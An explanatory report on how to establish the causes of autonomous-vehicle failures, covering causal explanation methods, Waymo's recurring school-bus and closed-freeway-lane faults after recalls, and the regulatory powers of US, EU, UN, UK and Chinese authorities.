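Similarity alone doesn't prove a cause. If every image in a group contains a bridge's shadow, every image also contains a bridge, so either could be the cause. A third method in the thesis, SEDE, makes a suspected cause easier to test by generating similar images in a simulator and learning a rule from the settings that produce failures. The rule might be, for example, that the network fails when a person has turned their head more than 50 degrees. Engineers can then test the rule with head angles above and below 50 degrees, keeping everything else unchanged.

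### Which explanations could count as evidence

An accurate explanation may still be the wrong kind to answer an investigator's question. A ranking of the most important inputs, for example, doesn't show which of them affected the others. Priyadershi, Pitale and colleagues looked for such mismatches in *Output Type Before Quality* (2026). They drew 19 criteria from three ISO safety publications and a University of York guide, and divided them among seven stages of a vehicle's development and use.

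Four of the criteria concern investigating incidents. An explanation should locate the fault, separate its root cause from the symptoms, show whether the trigger was already known, and help the company update its safety case. The researchers asked whether each type of explanation could in principle meet each criterion. The table gives their results for all 19.

| Output | Meets | Partly meets | Fails |
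| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Structural causal model: a graph of which variables affect which, with equations | 16 | 3 | 0 |
| Causal trace: a path from an effect back to its cause | 9 | 7 | 3 |
| Counterfactual: a similar scene with a different result | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| SHAP: a ranking of inputs by importance | 4 | 6 | 9 |
| A written reason from the driving model | 3 | 9 | 7 |
| Grad-CAM: a heat map | 2 | 3 | 14 |

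The causal model scored eight out of eight points for incident investigation, and the best non-causal method scored four. A method earned two points for each criterion it met and one for each it partly met. Priyadershi and colleagues conclude that causal methods are structurally necessary at the stages of incident investigation, hazard identification and training data management. They found other methods comparable or sufficient at the other four stages, including runtime monitoring.

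The rubric is a proposal that no standards body has to follow. The researchers, all NVIDIA employees, scored the methods themselves and took "causal" in the standards to mean something an intervention could test. They acknowledge that a looser reading would favour causal methods less. They also stress that a suitable type of explanation can still be wrong, and their experiment shows how easily that happens.

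Researchers ran an NVIDIA driving model on 1,996 recorded clips and damaged the images in seven ways, including fog, rain and changes in brightness. They then used algorithms to infer a causal model from the results. The causal model linked only three of the seven kinds of damage to changes in the planned path. With a less strict statistical threshold, it also linked fog, but it still missed rain, motion blur and blocked sensors. Attempts to identify the kind of damage from its later effects were right 30.4% of the time, no better than always guessing the most common answer.

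A simple comparison of each damaged clip with the original showed effects for all seven. Priyadershi and colleagues call this correlational evidence that can suggest where to look. That seems too modest, because they ran a controlled experiment: they damaged the images themselves and kept the clips otherwise the same, like replaying the bridge scene without its shadow. A regulator choosing between a sophisticated causal graph and a set of careful replays should probably trust the replays first.

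### Where the tests can mislead

The King's papers assume that the same scene always produces the same run. But if software fails in only 90 of 100 replays of a scene, a search that runs each altered scene once will find that about a tenth of the irrelevant changes seem to prevent the crash, purely by chance. Running each altered scene ten times would largely solve this, but would take ten times as much computation.

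Replays are also limited because the recorded data contains only what the sensors registered along the path the car actually took. If the repaired car braked earlier or steered elsewhere, it would receive different images and other drivers would react differently, so a simulator has to generate both from then on. Replays can therefore show quite reliably whether the software would have begun to brake, but less reliably whether the car would have avoided the crash.

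When engineers paint out the shadow, the car may respond to the smooth patch they leave behind. They can check by painting out an equally large piece of plain road nearby. If this also stops the braking, the shadow may not have been the cause.

Investigators can only find causes among the variables they have chosen. Elimelech and colleagues treated the shape of the track as fixed, so a bend could never appear in their explanations, even if the car would have avoided the same obstacles on a straight road. In the bridge case, an investigator who listed "bridge" but not "shadow" could remove the bridge from the simulation, see the braking stop and blame the bridge. That would be true, because the bridge cast the shadow, but it could lead the company to test bridges even on cloudy days and overlook the shadows of road signs. Replaying the scene with the bridge but no shadow, and then with the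 shadow but no bridge, would show which one made the car brake.

A failure can have several causes along the same chain. For example, a car may brake because its planner received a false obstacle, which happened because the perception network mistook a shadow for one, perhaps because the training data contained few shadows. In Priyadershi and colleagues' experiment, a change in brightness moved one planned path by 32 metres on their combined measure. SHAP ranked brightness only eighth, below features that mostly described the shape of the path, and the causal model also identified a symptom. An engineer who relied on either would have started investigating too late in the chain.

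A replay can't test the claim about training data, because it doesn't change the trained network. Engineers would have to train one version with extra pictures of shadows and another with the same number of extra pictures of something else. Two training runs on the same data can produce different results, so the engineers would need to train each version several times. This is expensive, but otherwise the company can't tell whether the pictures of shadows helped or whether any additional training would have worked as well.

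Replays also can't show which of several true causes a company should fix. When several changes might each have prevented a crash, as in Tempe, the choice depends on what the company controls and which other crashes each change would prevent.

### Who can run the tests

Most of these tests require running the software but not understanding how it works inside. A regulator could therefore check a company's claim without receiving the source code or the network's weights. It could send the company scenes to replay while an observer watches, or run a sealed copy of the software on a computer that the company can't alter. It would still need the exact version that was driving and the recording of the failure, and a sealed copy would be of little use if the recording were incomplete. In the Florida crash, only Tesla could read the car's data.

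If the company runs the tests alone, it can choose which results to report. Suppose it tests 20 factors that have no effect and accepts any result that chance would produce one time in 20. On average, one of the 20 factors will look like a cause. Chance could explain a drop from 90 failures to 80, but a drop from 90 to 10 is far too large.

To guard against this, a regulator could ask the company to name the cause and predict the results before it runs the replays. Someone outside the company would choose the new scenes, including some where a rival explanation predicts a different result. The company would then report every test, including those that didn't match its predictions.

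## What happened when Waymo's repaired vehicles returned, 2025 to 2026

Waymo repaired two faults in its robotaxis in 2025 and 2026, and both seemed to come back. One fault led cars to drive past stopped school buses, and the other led them to drive into freeway lanes that road crews had closed. Waymo reported no collisions from the school bus fault or from the freeway entries of autumn 2026.

Much of the evidence comes from the defect reports that Waymo wrote and filed with NHTSA for each recall. Each report is about four pages long.

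### Why the cars drove past school buses

Every US state requires drivers to stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights with its stop arm out. NHTSA began investigating Waymo on 17 October 2025 after media reports, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). The reports were about a driverless car in Atlanta. In a later letter to Waymo, NHTSA said the car came out of a side street, crossed in front of the bus near students getting off, and turned left around it.

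Waymo gave its explanation on 10 December in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The software had features meant to stop a car from blocking "priority vehicles", such as buses. A release dated 20 August, which Waymo deployed widely in mid-September, changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. After that, the software sometimes classified a car stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle. The car then drove on to clear the way while the bus's stop arm was still out.

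The features were in earlier software without causing this behaviour, and the new predictions apparently did harm only because those features acted on them. Engineers testing either part alone could easily have missed the problem, but running the old and new releases through the same recorded stops at school buses might have exposed it.

This account is fairly specific, with a counterfactual cause and, at the level of software functions, a mechanism. Waymo did not explain why the new method misjudged the buses' intent, and its engineers did not need to know why to make the repair. They changed the priorities so that staying stopped for a school bus took precedence over getting out of another vehicle's way.

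Waymo's field safety committee approved the change on 30 October, and the company installed it in all affected cars between 5 and 17 November, along with other improvements to how they drive around school buses. The cars stayed in service throughout. On 2 December, after looking at how often human drivers illegally pass school buses, Waymo's safety board decided to file a recall covering 3,067 vehicles.

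Waymo left the federal form's "Description of the cause" box blank in this filing and in its June 2026 filing on freeways. It gave its account of the cause under other headings, so the blank boxes are not evidence that the company was hiding the cause or didn't know it.

### Violations after the repair

The Austin Independent School District in Texas, which has cameras on its buses, reported in a letter of 20 November 2025 that Waymo's cars had illegally passed its buses 19 times since the school year began. Five of those incidents came in November after Waymo said it had updated its software, according to Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars* (2025). Some of the five may have involved cars without the update, which Waymo did not finish installing until 17 November.

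That explanation can't account for an incident on 1 December, when a Waymo car passed a bus while students were boarding. The district's police chief said the bus had been stopped with its red lights flashing for nearly a minute.

The district had asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 in the morning and from 3 to 7 in the afternoon. This restriction, about eight hours a day, would have contained the fault whatever its cause. Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's defects office, asked Waymo whether it had stopped driving at those times or planned to. A district spokesman said the company refused the request, according to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025). Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said the updates had raised performance "to a level better than human drivers", according to KSAT's *Waymo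 recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025).

The best-documented later case happened in Austin on 12 January 2026. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives preliminary findings. An empty Waymo car approaching a school bus from the opposite direction was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent Waymo's remote assistance staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms.

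The recall described cars that wrongly judged they were in the way, whereas this car stopped correctly, sent a question to a person and received a wrong answer. Neither the recall's software change nor a complete explanation of the driving network would have prevented that wrong answer. The NTSB had not yet determined the probable cause. It would be useful to know why the car needed a person's help with a bus whose lights were flashing in clear daylight, and why a single answer was enough for it to proceed. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, which somewhat supports Waymo's comparison with human drivers, though one of them was following the Waymo car.

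By 20 January, the district had confirmed 24 violations, as Ekbatani (2026), in *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*, reported.

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query to assess whether the repair was adequate. In the opening document, NHTSA wrote that most of the incidents reported during its first investigation had happened after the repair was complete. It will also look for the causes of these later incidents. The query covers 2,895 vehicles, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Waymo told Reuters that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

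NHTSA's statement that most of the incidents came after the repair may sound worse than it is, because the faulty release was in wide use for about two months before the repair, while nearly a year passed between the repair and the query. Without the number of school buses the cars met in each period, readers can't tell from the statement whether the rate rose or fell. But the number of later incidents is probably not small. Austin and Atlanta had recorded about 25 violations by early December 2025. If NHTSA counted nearly all of those as coming before the repair, it must have counted at least as many after it.

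Waymo's point about citations deserves some weight. The company linked 12 citations to the fault over about seven weeks in autumn 2025. Schools were open for roughly 20 weeks between the end of March and early November 2026, and going that long without a citation would be good evidence that the citation rate had fallen by about 90% or more. It would be weaker evidence that violations had fallen, because a car is cited only if somebody records the violation and the police act. The improvement also can't be credited to the November 2025 repair, since violations continued into the winter and Waymo kept making changes.

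### Into closed freeway lanes

Waymo opened freeway rides in Phoenix, Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area in November 2025, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Its cars began entering construction zones in spring 2026. The table combines Waymo's filing on those entries with a press account of its later filing.

| Dates in 2026 | Entries | Waymo's response |
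| --- | --- | --- |
| 11 and 19 April (Phoenix) | 6 | Restricted freeway driving until it had improved the cars' awareness of closures |
| 18 May (San Francisco Bay Area) | 7 | Restricted freeway driving again, then recalled the software |
| 1 October to 6 November | 8 | No nationwide halt yet |
| 9 November | 3 | Stopped freeway rides nationwide on 11 November, then filed another recall |

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026, version of 17 June) describes the spring entries. In Phoenix, the cars did not recognise ramp closure signs and drove past them into planned roadworks. In the Bay Area, cars already on the freeway drove between the cones into the closed lane next to theirs. The measures Waymo took after Phoenix may have worked well for closed ramps but done little about cones in the middle of a freeway.

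Elliot Slade, who was riding in a Waymo car that went through roadworks in May, told CBS News that the car sped up despite the signs and lights.

After the May entries, Waymo restricted freeway driving again until it could identify and address the "root causes". It then attributed the entries to the software giving too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or" failing to recognise the construction zone.

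The two causes call for different repairs. If a lorry drifts towards the car, the software might register that the next lane is closed but steer into it anyway to avoid the lorry, or it might treat the closed lane as free. Engineers should usually be able to tell which happened from the event record, because it would show the lane as closed only in the first case. Waymo may have written "and/or" because the seven cars failed in different ways, or because its engineers could not separate the causes.

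### The June repair and the return

Waymo's amended filing of 2 July describes the repair more fully. According to Waymo, the new software recognised freeway roadworks better and gave them more appropriate priority. It also slowed the car if it detected that the car might be in a construction zone, and responded better to emergency vehicles there. The company also got better at identifying planned roadworks in advance and made its remote staff better able to help a car that had entered a zone.

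The repair therefore covered both suspected causes and added some containment. But the car slows down only after detecting that it may be among roadworks, so the containment fails if the car doesn't recognise them at all. A speed limit on every stretch with planned roadworks would apply even if the car failed to recognise them, though it would miss closures nobody had entered on a map.

Waymo decided on the recall on 8 June and began installing the software on 16 June. It resumed freeway driving on 25 June, 17 days after the decision, and finished the installation on 29 June. The 17 June filing mentioned only "software improvements" and additional operating procedures. The detailed description appeared a week after the first cars had returned.

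Waymo's filing dates the return to June, but press accounts put it in July. Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026), a repost and a weak source, gives 29 July in Phoenix, and Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026) also gives July. Both months could be right if the cars first drove on freeways without paying passengers, but the filing doesn't specify what kind of driving resumed.

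### California's order of 11 November

On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered a closed construction area on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another Waymo car tried to get past California Highway Patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280, according to *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026). Officers had to block its path with their own cars. Freedom Bunker reported that the officers were holding traffic so that debris could be cleared.

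The second incident exposed a possible gap in the June repair. As Waymo described it, the improved response to emergency vehicles applied when a car detected that it might be in a construction zone, and a moving police roadblock on an open freeway is not a construction zone. If the improvement was limited in that way, Waymo had repaired the cars' response to police in the setting where it had caused trouble but not in a closely related one.

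On 11 November, California's vehicle regulator, the DMV, barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, both for testing and for carrying passengers. The agency called the cars an "imminent hazard" because they had repeatedly driven into roadworks where workers were present. The order, which became public on 17 November, will remain in force until Waymo shows that it has corrected the faults. CBS News reported that the DMV wants evidence that the cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations on the road, which is a broader requirement than correcting the fault in the June recall. The DMV will then review whether freeway driving can resume, according to the same report.

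The DMV said the November incidents had happened despite an earlier restriction and corrective measures. Waymo called them "largely isolated incidents", according to *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026). The company nonetheless stopped freeway rides in every market on the day of the order, which was more than California could require.

Philip Koopman, quoted in WPXI's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways* (2026), welcomed the order and called it "more of a firm hand than we've seen before." He also pointed out that losing freeways hurts Waymo's airport business. The company therefore has a strong reason to quickly find a repair that satisfies the DMV.

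On 19 November, Waymo filed two more recalls, one of which (26E086) concerned closed freeway lanes. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reported that the company counted eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. The total of 11 comes from this secondary account. The DMV dates its three-car incident to 5 November, so either two groups of three cars entered closures within four days or one of the dates is wrong.

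The other recall covered cars that did not stay stopped for police directing traffic by hand. It followed a collision in which a car obeyed an officer's directions and then something temporarily blocked the officer from view, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. Waymo had finished that repair on 6 November, before it filed the recall, but was still developing the freeway repair. At the start of December, it was keeping all 4,488 driverless cars off freeways as an interim remedy.

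### Four readings of the recurrence

Waymo may have named the wrong cause, or found one cause and missed others. A different fault may have produced the same result. Or the cars may have met more school buses and closed lanes than before. More than one of these explanations may be true, and the two cases may have different explanations.

Waymo seems unlikely to have misidentified the cause of the school bus problem, because the behaviour appeared with a particular release and the company could say which old feature the new predictions had triggered. Its explanation for the freeway problem was so broad that it could hardly have been wrong. A car that enters a closed lane has usually either failed to recognise the closure or prioritised something else. Waymo's "and/or" wording covers both, so the explanation rules out very little and does little to help engineers predict which closures will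 cause trouble.

There is a stronger case that Waymo found only some of the causes. In October 2025, its engineers were studying why its cars had begun passing school buses more often. This approach can identify what changed but miss older causes. If cars had occasionally passed buses before August for some other reason, they would continue to do so after engineers removed the new cause. Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault, whereas Austin alone counted 20 by 1 December. Waymo and Austin may have counted differently, but at least some of the other eight probably had another cause.

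A repair can also be incomplete even when the cause has been correctly identified. Waymo said the June software improved recognition of roadworks, but did not say it recognised them all. If the old software missed one closure in 1,000 and the new software misses one in 3,000, the repair has cut misses by two-thirds, but a large fleet will still drive into closed lanes.

The Austin incident of 12 January clearly involved a different fault, because the car went ahead after a person gave it a wrong answer. The evidence of a different fault is weaker for the freeways. The June recall covered only Waymo's fifth-generation system, while the November recall also covered the sixth. If sixth-generation cars made some of the autumn entries, the June repair may never have applied to them. A later software release could also have undone part of the repair, much as the August 2025 release triggered a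 fault in features that had previously worked well.

More freeway driving certainly contributed to the recurrence. Freeway rides began in Miami in May and in Austin in September, and the number of cars in Waymo's freeway recalls rose by 16% between June and November. But it can't explain a recurrence by itself, because if a repair removes a fault, more driving won't bring it back.

A rough comparison of entry rates can test whether greater exposure to closures explains the entries after the June repair. Waymo's filing lists 13 entries in the roughly 26 weeks between the start of freeway rides and 18 May, or one every two weeks. There were 11 in the 15 weeks after 29 July, about one and a half times that rate. If the repair had made an entry ten times less likely at each closure, the cars would have had to pass about 15 times as many closures a week as before. Waymo also mentioned "other events"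 in the spring without counting them. If the true number for the earlier period was double, the cars would have had to pass seven or eight times as many closures a week, which is still hard to believe. So the repair probably fell well short of a tenfold improvement, at least for the kinds of closures the cars met that autumn.

In the freeway case, it therefore seems most likely that Waymo found only part of the cause or fixed only part of the problem, and that more driving added to the number of incidents. In the school bus case, Waymo also seems to have found only part of the cause, and there seems to have been at least one separate fault. Confirming either conclusion would require records that Waymo has not published.

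### What each position can claim

People who want the AI's decisions explained before its vehicles return can point out that Waymo twice thought it understood a failure well enough to carry on, and that similar failures followed both times. Their argument is reasonable for the freeway failures, because engineers who knew which features of a closure the network relied on could have tested the June software on closures that lacked them. The argument is weaker for the school bus failures. Waymo had a clear account of the mechanism there, and the best-documented later violation came from a remote worker's mistake, which knowledge about the network would not have revealed.

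People who would judge the cars by their driving can reply that nobody was reported hurt, that Waymo's overall injury record remained far better than that of human drivers, and that driving data revealed both recurrences. Citations for passing school buses also apparently stopped, even though nobody outside Waymo had a full explanation. But they can't defend the June return to freeways by that standard, because the cars went back nine days after Waymo began installing the new software. The company must have relied mostly on testing. Waymo's injury comparison also didn't include freeways.

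A longer wait might not have helped much either. If Waymo's count starts on 1 October because there were no earlier entries, the cars drove for nine weeks after 29 July without one. At the spring rate of one entry every two weeks, the chance of this happening if nothing had improved would be about 1%, and a regulator might have called the repair a success. But the 13 spring entries happened on only three days. If they are counted as three events, the chance rises to about 35%, and nine weeks without an entry would have been weak evidence that the repair had worked.

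People who require a proven cause can argue that the June return would have failed their test, because an explanation containing "and/or" is not a proven cause and no outsider is known to have checked the repair. They would also have required Waymo to look beyond cones and ramps to other ways people close a lane, such as a line of police cars. This is probably the strongest claim of the three, but it is about what a check would have found, and nobody ran one. In the school bus case, the November repair would have passed a narrow version of their test, because Waymo had a specific cause and a change that addressed it. Only a wider search, covering every way a car could end up passing a bus, would have included the remote assistance staff.

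Containment has worked better when it was complete. Cars that are kept off freeways can't enter closed freeway lanes, but partial limits didn't keep cars out of floodwater. Waymo reported in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) that its cars might slow but not stop for flooded lanes on faster roads. By 20 April it had tightened the cars' weather limits and updated their maps, according to NHTSA (2026), but in May it had to pause service in Georgia and Texas because cars were entering flooded streets, CBS News reported.

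### The records that would decide

Waymo presumably holds most of what an investigator would need to choose between the readings.

| Record | What it could settle |
| --- | --- |
| Software version and hardware generation for each incident | Whether the repair was installed, and whether the failures began with a later release |
| Logged objects and closures before each freeway entry | Whether the car failed to recognise the closure or gave something else priority |
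| Messages between the cars and remote staff | How many violations followed a wrong answer from a person |
| Number of closures and stopped school buses encountered each month | Whether the failure rate per encounter fell after the repair |

Replaying the scenes with different software versions would add the most information. Engineers could run the May software through the closures that cars entered in the autumn. If it failed as often as the autumn software, the June repair had made no difference in those scenes. If it stayed out, something Waymo changed after May had probably made the cars worse. Engineers could also run the autumn software through the scenes of 18 May. If it stayed out of those lanes but still entered the lanes near Burlingame, Waymo had fixed the failures it knew about but misjudged how far the fault extended.

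## What standards and regulators require before a return

Waymo can withhold most of the records that would explain its repeated failures unless someone has the power to demand them. Several published standards describe how a company should investigate such failures, and regulators in the United States, Europe, Britain and China have varying powers over whether the vehicles drive. None of these rules requires a company to explain the whole driving network before its vehicles return to the road. They differ in how much the company must find out about the particular failure and in who checks its findings.

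### Standards that companies can choose to follow

The standards are voluntary. They bind a company only if a law, an approval authority or a customer's contract requires them.

UL 4600, which the American standards body UL first published in 2020, is built around the safety case. Philip Koopman led the drafting. Under clause 16, a company attaches measurable indicators to the claims in its case. For the invented car that braked at a bridge, one claim might be that the car brakes hard needlessly less than once in a million miles. If the fleet does this five times in a million miles, the claim is false, and the company must find out why and correct the car or the argument. Engineers can also look up which other claims relied on the same tests. This applies the argument that an unexpected failure should reduce confidence in the maker's other beliefs about the car.

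Clause 17 of UL 4600 covers assessment by someone independent of the developers, though the assessor may work for the same company. The standard sets no maximum crash rate and doesn't require the neural network to be explainable.

ISO 21448, from 2022, deals with hazards that arise even though no part has broken, as in the Uber and Cruise crashes. Under clause 7, engineers identify the weakness in the design and the "triggering condition" that exposes it. At the bridge, the shadow is the triggering condition and the weakness is the network's tendency to treat dark patches as obstacles. Clause 8 covers changes to the design, including limits on where the car may drive. Clauses 10 and 11 cover testing in known hazardous scenarios and the search for unknown ones, and clause 13 covers monitoring after release. A company that followed all of these clauses would establish the counterfactual cause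 and much of the scope of the fault, but it could name the weakness without finding it inside the network.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, applies the same approach to AI in road vehicles. It is a "publicly available specification", which is more provisional than a full ISO standard. Clause 13 covers safety analysis of the AI system, and clause 14 covers measures during operation. The specification comes closer to examining the mechanism behind a failure, because the analysis includes errors in the data and the training. In the bridge case, engineers would have to consider whether the training data contained too few shadows, which they can't establish by replaying the scene. The specification treats explainability as one useful property among several.

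The University of York's 2021 AMLAS guidance helps developers build a safety argument for a single learned component, such as a pedestrian detector. It has six stages, from defining the component's role to deploying it. The last stage includes a log of errors the component may make within a larger system. AMLAS has no separate procedure for investigating a crash, so after one, a company would have to find the stage where the fault went undetected and redo the argument from there.

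IEEE 7001, from 2021, is a standard for transparency. Alan Winfield, who proposed the "ethical black box" with Marina Jirotka, chaired the group that wrote it. It defines levels from 0 to 5 for each of several audiences, including accident investigators. The higher levels for investigators require a record of the machine's decisions and the reasons for them, as well as what it did. Developers state which level a product needs and then assess whether it reaches that level. The standard sets no minimum for cars, so a maker can conform with a basic recorder. A recorded reason also may not be the real reason for a decision, as the tests on Alpamayo showed, and an assessor who only checked that the log contained reasons would miss this.

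Together, these documents describe most of what the middle position would require. Their weakness is that the company usually chooses the assessor and can keep the results private.

### Recalls and crash reports in the United States

After an American recall, the maker mostly decides for itself whether its vehicles are fit to drive. Once it decides that they have a safety defect, it has five working days to tell NHTSA. Federal regulation requires it to describe the defect, the risk, the main events that led to its decision and the planned remedy. NHTSA's form also has a box for the cause, but Waymo left it blank in two filings and both recalls went ahead.

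NHTSA doesn't approve the remedy in advance, and an unrepaired vehicle is usually allowed to keep driving. If the remedy proves inadequate, the agency can investigate and order a better one. Its query into Waymo's school bus repair, for example, came in November 2026, almost a year after Waymo installed the repair.

NHTSA publishes the recall filings, which give the company's account of the defect. The filings don't include the logs, so almost nobody outside the company can test that account.

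A separate NHTSA standing order, amended in June 2025, requires companies to report serious crashes involving an ADS within five days and many lesser ones monthly. NHTSA publishes the data, but a company can mark its description of a crash as confidential, and Tesla has done so routinely. The order covers only crashes, so it does not require a report when a driverless car passes a stopped school bus or enters a closed freeway lane without hitting anything. Both failures recurred in Waymo's fleet after a repair.

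NHTSA has been considering wider rules. In January 2026, its *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) requested comments on an international draft that would require a safety case, an audited safety management system and monitoring after release. Its questions included how the draft might relate to future American rules. Countries that sign up to such a regulation are expected to start incorporating it into national law, but they can decline if they explain why. In October, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulation, NHTSA sent the international working group a paper on topics including driverless deployment, behaviour after a crash and continuous safety monitoring. Neither step obliges an American company to prove the cause of a failure.

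### Suspending and restoring a permit in California

California has a stronger power, because a driverless car needs a permit from the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). State regulations let the DMV suspend a permit if the vehicles' performance shows they are unsafe for the public, or if the maker has misrepresented safety information. The DMV can do so immediately when people on the road are in danger. The company can contest the decision, but its cars stay off the road in the meantime.

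To get the permit back, the company has to correct what led to the suspension, and the DMV decides whether it has done so. The rules don't specify what kind of proof is enough, so the agency can fit its demands to the failure. In the Waymo order, it wanted evidence covering emergency vehicles as well as roadworks. But outsiders can't easily tell what standard a company has met. When the DMV suspended Cruise's permit in 2023, it said it had given Cruise the steps for reinstatement, but its announcement didn't list them.

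Revised rules that the DMV proposed in April 2025 would require companies to report stuck vehicles and hard braking, as well as collisions. They would also let the DMV limit a fleet's size, its speed, or the areas and weather it operates in, instead of suspending the whole permit. The DMV's freeway order against Waymo is a narrower restriction of this kind.

A company that charges for rides also needs a permit from the California Public Utilities Commission, so satisfying the DMV may not be enough to restart a robotaxi service.

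### Type approval in Europe

EU Regulation 2022/1426 sets the rules that approval authorities apply to fully automated vehicles. According to its recitals, it covers the maker's system for managing safety, the traffic scenarios the authority should consider, and the criteria for judging whether the design deals with the relevant hazards. It also covers the credibility of simulations and the data makers must report once vehicles are in use.

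In the EU, authorities get their power to stop a vehicle mainly from the general type-approval law, Regulation 2018/858. If an authority finds that a vehicle presents a serious risk, it can require the maker to correct the problem, and can restrict or withdraw the vehicle if the maker doesn't. Member states also decide where driverless services may operate.

In the United States, a manufacturer files its own account of a repair, while a European authority can examine the documents behind that account. The European authority is therefore more likely to notice when a company's evidence is insufficient, provided it has staff who can evaluate a trained network. The public learns less in Europe, because the approval file is largely confidential.

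### The United Nations regulation

A United Nations forum adopted international rules for ADSs on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The rules have two parallel texts. UN Regulation 185 is for countries whose authorities approve vehicles and recognise each other's approvals. Global Technical Regulation 26 also suits countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

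Regulation 185 was not yet in force in December 2026. The United Nations (2026) sent the draft to governments on 30 July. It will count as adopted and take effect unless more than a fifth of the participating countries object within six months. The earliest it could take effect is late January 2027.

The draft UN regulation requires the maker to submit a safety case, undergo an audit and show that its simulations and tests are credible, according to Connected Automated Driving's summary. Vehicles must record data relevant to safety, and makers must report critical and significant occurrences. Japan's representative explained that the rules rely more on these elements than on strict tests with pass marks, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems : Proposal for a new UN Regulation* (2026).

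That leaves much to the judgment of the authority that reads the safety case. Switzerland asked whether the powers in one paragraph of the draft would also belong to authorities that only receive another country's approval. Britain's representative replied that the requirement applied only to the authority granting the approval. A country where a car fails might therefore depend partly on a foreign authority's view of the evidence, though it would still control its own traffic law.

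How far a maker must go after a failure was still under negotiation. A May 2026 proposal for the guidance accompanying the rules, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, states that makers analyse every occurrence after release, but that the analysis need not lead to corrective action. A maker could also close a case without carrying out every action it had identified. Not always requiring corrective action is sensible, because if a van hits a robotaxi waiting at a red light, there may be nothing to repair. Letting makers skip actions they have identified is riskier, because a maker could find a cause, decide that the consequences don't justify a repair, and keep its cars on the road. The Cruise employees who dismissed the tracking of a pedestrian through a crash as an "insane hypothetical" might have closed the case in this way.

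In April, the European Commission's *ADS* (2026) also proposed deleting the word "expected" from an explanation of how reports lead to analysis and updates, to avoid implying an obligation. In October, according to GlobalAutoRegs, the Commission proposed that makers have an emergency recovery plan for failures that affect a whole fleet. Such a plan would have been useful in Wuhan.

### Should end-to-end systems have rules of their own?

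The negotiators have also begun to discuss whether a network that nobody can interpret needs different treatment. Japan collected views from governments and industry on end-to-end systems and reported the results to the UN group. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the respondents broadly agreed that Regulation 185 already suits these systems and should not treat them as a special case. They also considered explainability and root cause analysis important.

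These views may conflict in practice. Regulation 185 applies to any design because it concerns the safety case and the results, not how the software works. But some causes are much easier to find in a modular system than in a bare end-to-end one. If regulators accept whatever evidence the maker can readily produce, the end-to-end system gets an easier test. If they require the same proof for both, the maker of the end-to-end system has to do more work, but the rule can stay neutral.

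Japan proposed to explore explainability "as a foundation for root cause analysis and corrective actions" and said the work might lead to changes in Regulation 185 or its guidance. That purpose is narrower than Horrocks's demand that a company explain exactly why its system acted as it did. It also allows evidence other than stated reasons, such as replays.

### Britain's incident inspectors

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 assigns investigation to different people from those who decide whether a vehicle may drive. The Secretary of State authorises vehicles that can travel autonomously, safely and legally. The safety principles behind this decision must aim for vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, a higher standard than the average driver meets. The government can change, suspend or withdraw an authorisation if a vehicle no longer meets the requirements.

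The Act also provides for inspectors to investigate incidents. Much like the NTSB, they aim to identify and reduce risks, not to establish blame or liability. They can enter premises and demand information, so an inquiry would not depend on the company's voluntary cooperation. A vehicle's return doesn't have to wait for them to finish investigating or to explain its network.

The Act makes it an offence for companies to withhold safety information or give false information, with heavier penalties if someone dies or is seriously injured as a result. Under such a law, Cruise would have taken a much greater legal risk by playing a video and waiting for questions. This kind of rule makes the evidence about a failure more trustworthy, though it doesn't prove what caused the failure.

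The government planned to start the full scheme in the second half of 2027, with smaller passenger pilots under separate permits before then. No one had yet tested how inspectors would handle a failure inside an end-to-end network.

### The Baidu outage in Wuhan

On the evening of 31 March 2026, robotaxis from Apollo Go, a service of the Chinese technology company Baidu, stopped on roads in Wuhan and could not move. A traffic police officer said at least 100 cars had stopped, according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*. Other reports range from about 80 to about 200. Fortune (2026) reported that some cars stopped on overpasses and elevated roads, trapping passengers for up to two hours. Several vehicles behind them crashed, but the police said nobody was hurt.

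The doors opened, but some passengers were afraid to step out into fast traffic. One told Chinese media that the car's screen displayed a message saying help would come within five minutes. After ten minutes, he pressed the emergency button, and an agent blamed a network fault and let him leave. Another said the emergency calls kept cutting off and that he rang customer service more than 20 times before anyone answered.

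Baidu suspended its service across Wuhan the next day. On 2 April, the city's transport bureau said it was investigating the root cause and would publish the findings and corrective measures, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026), a repost of a Consumer Daily article.

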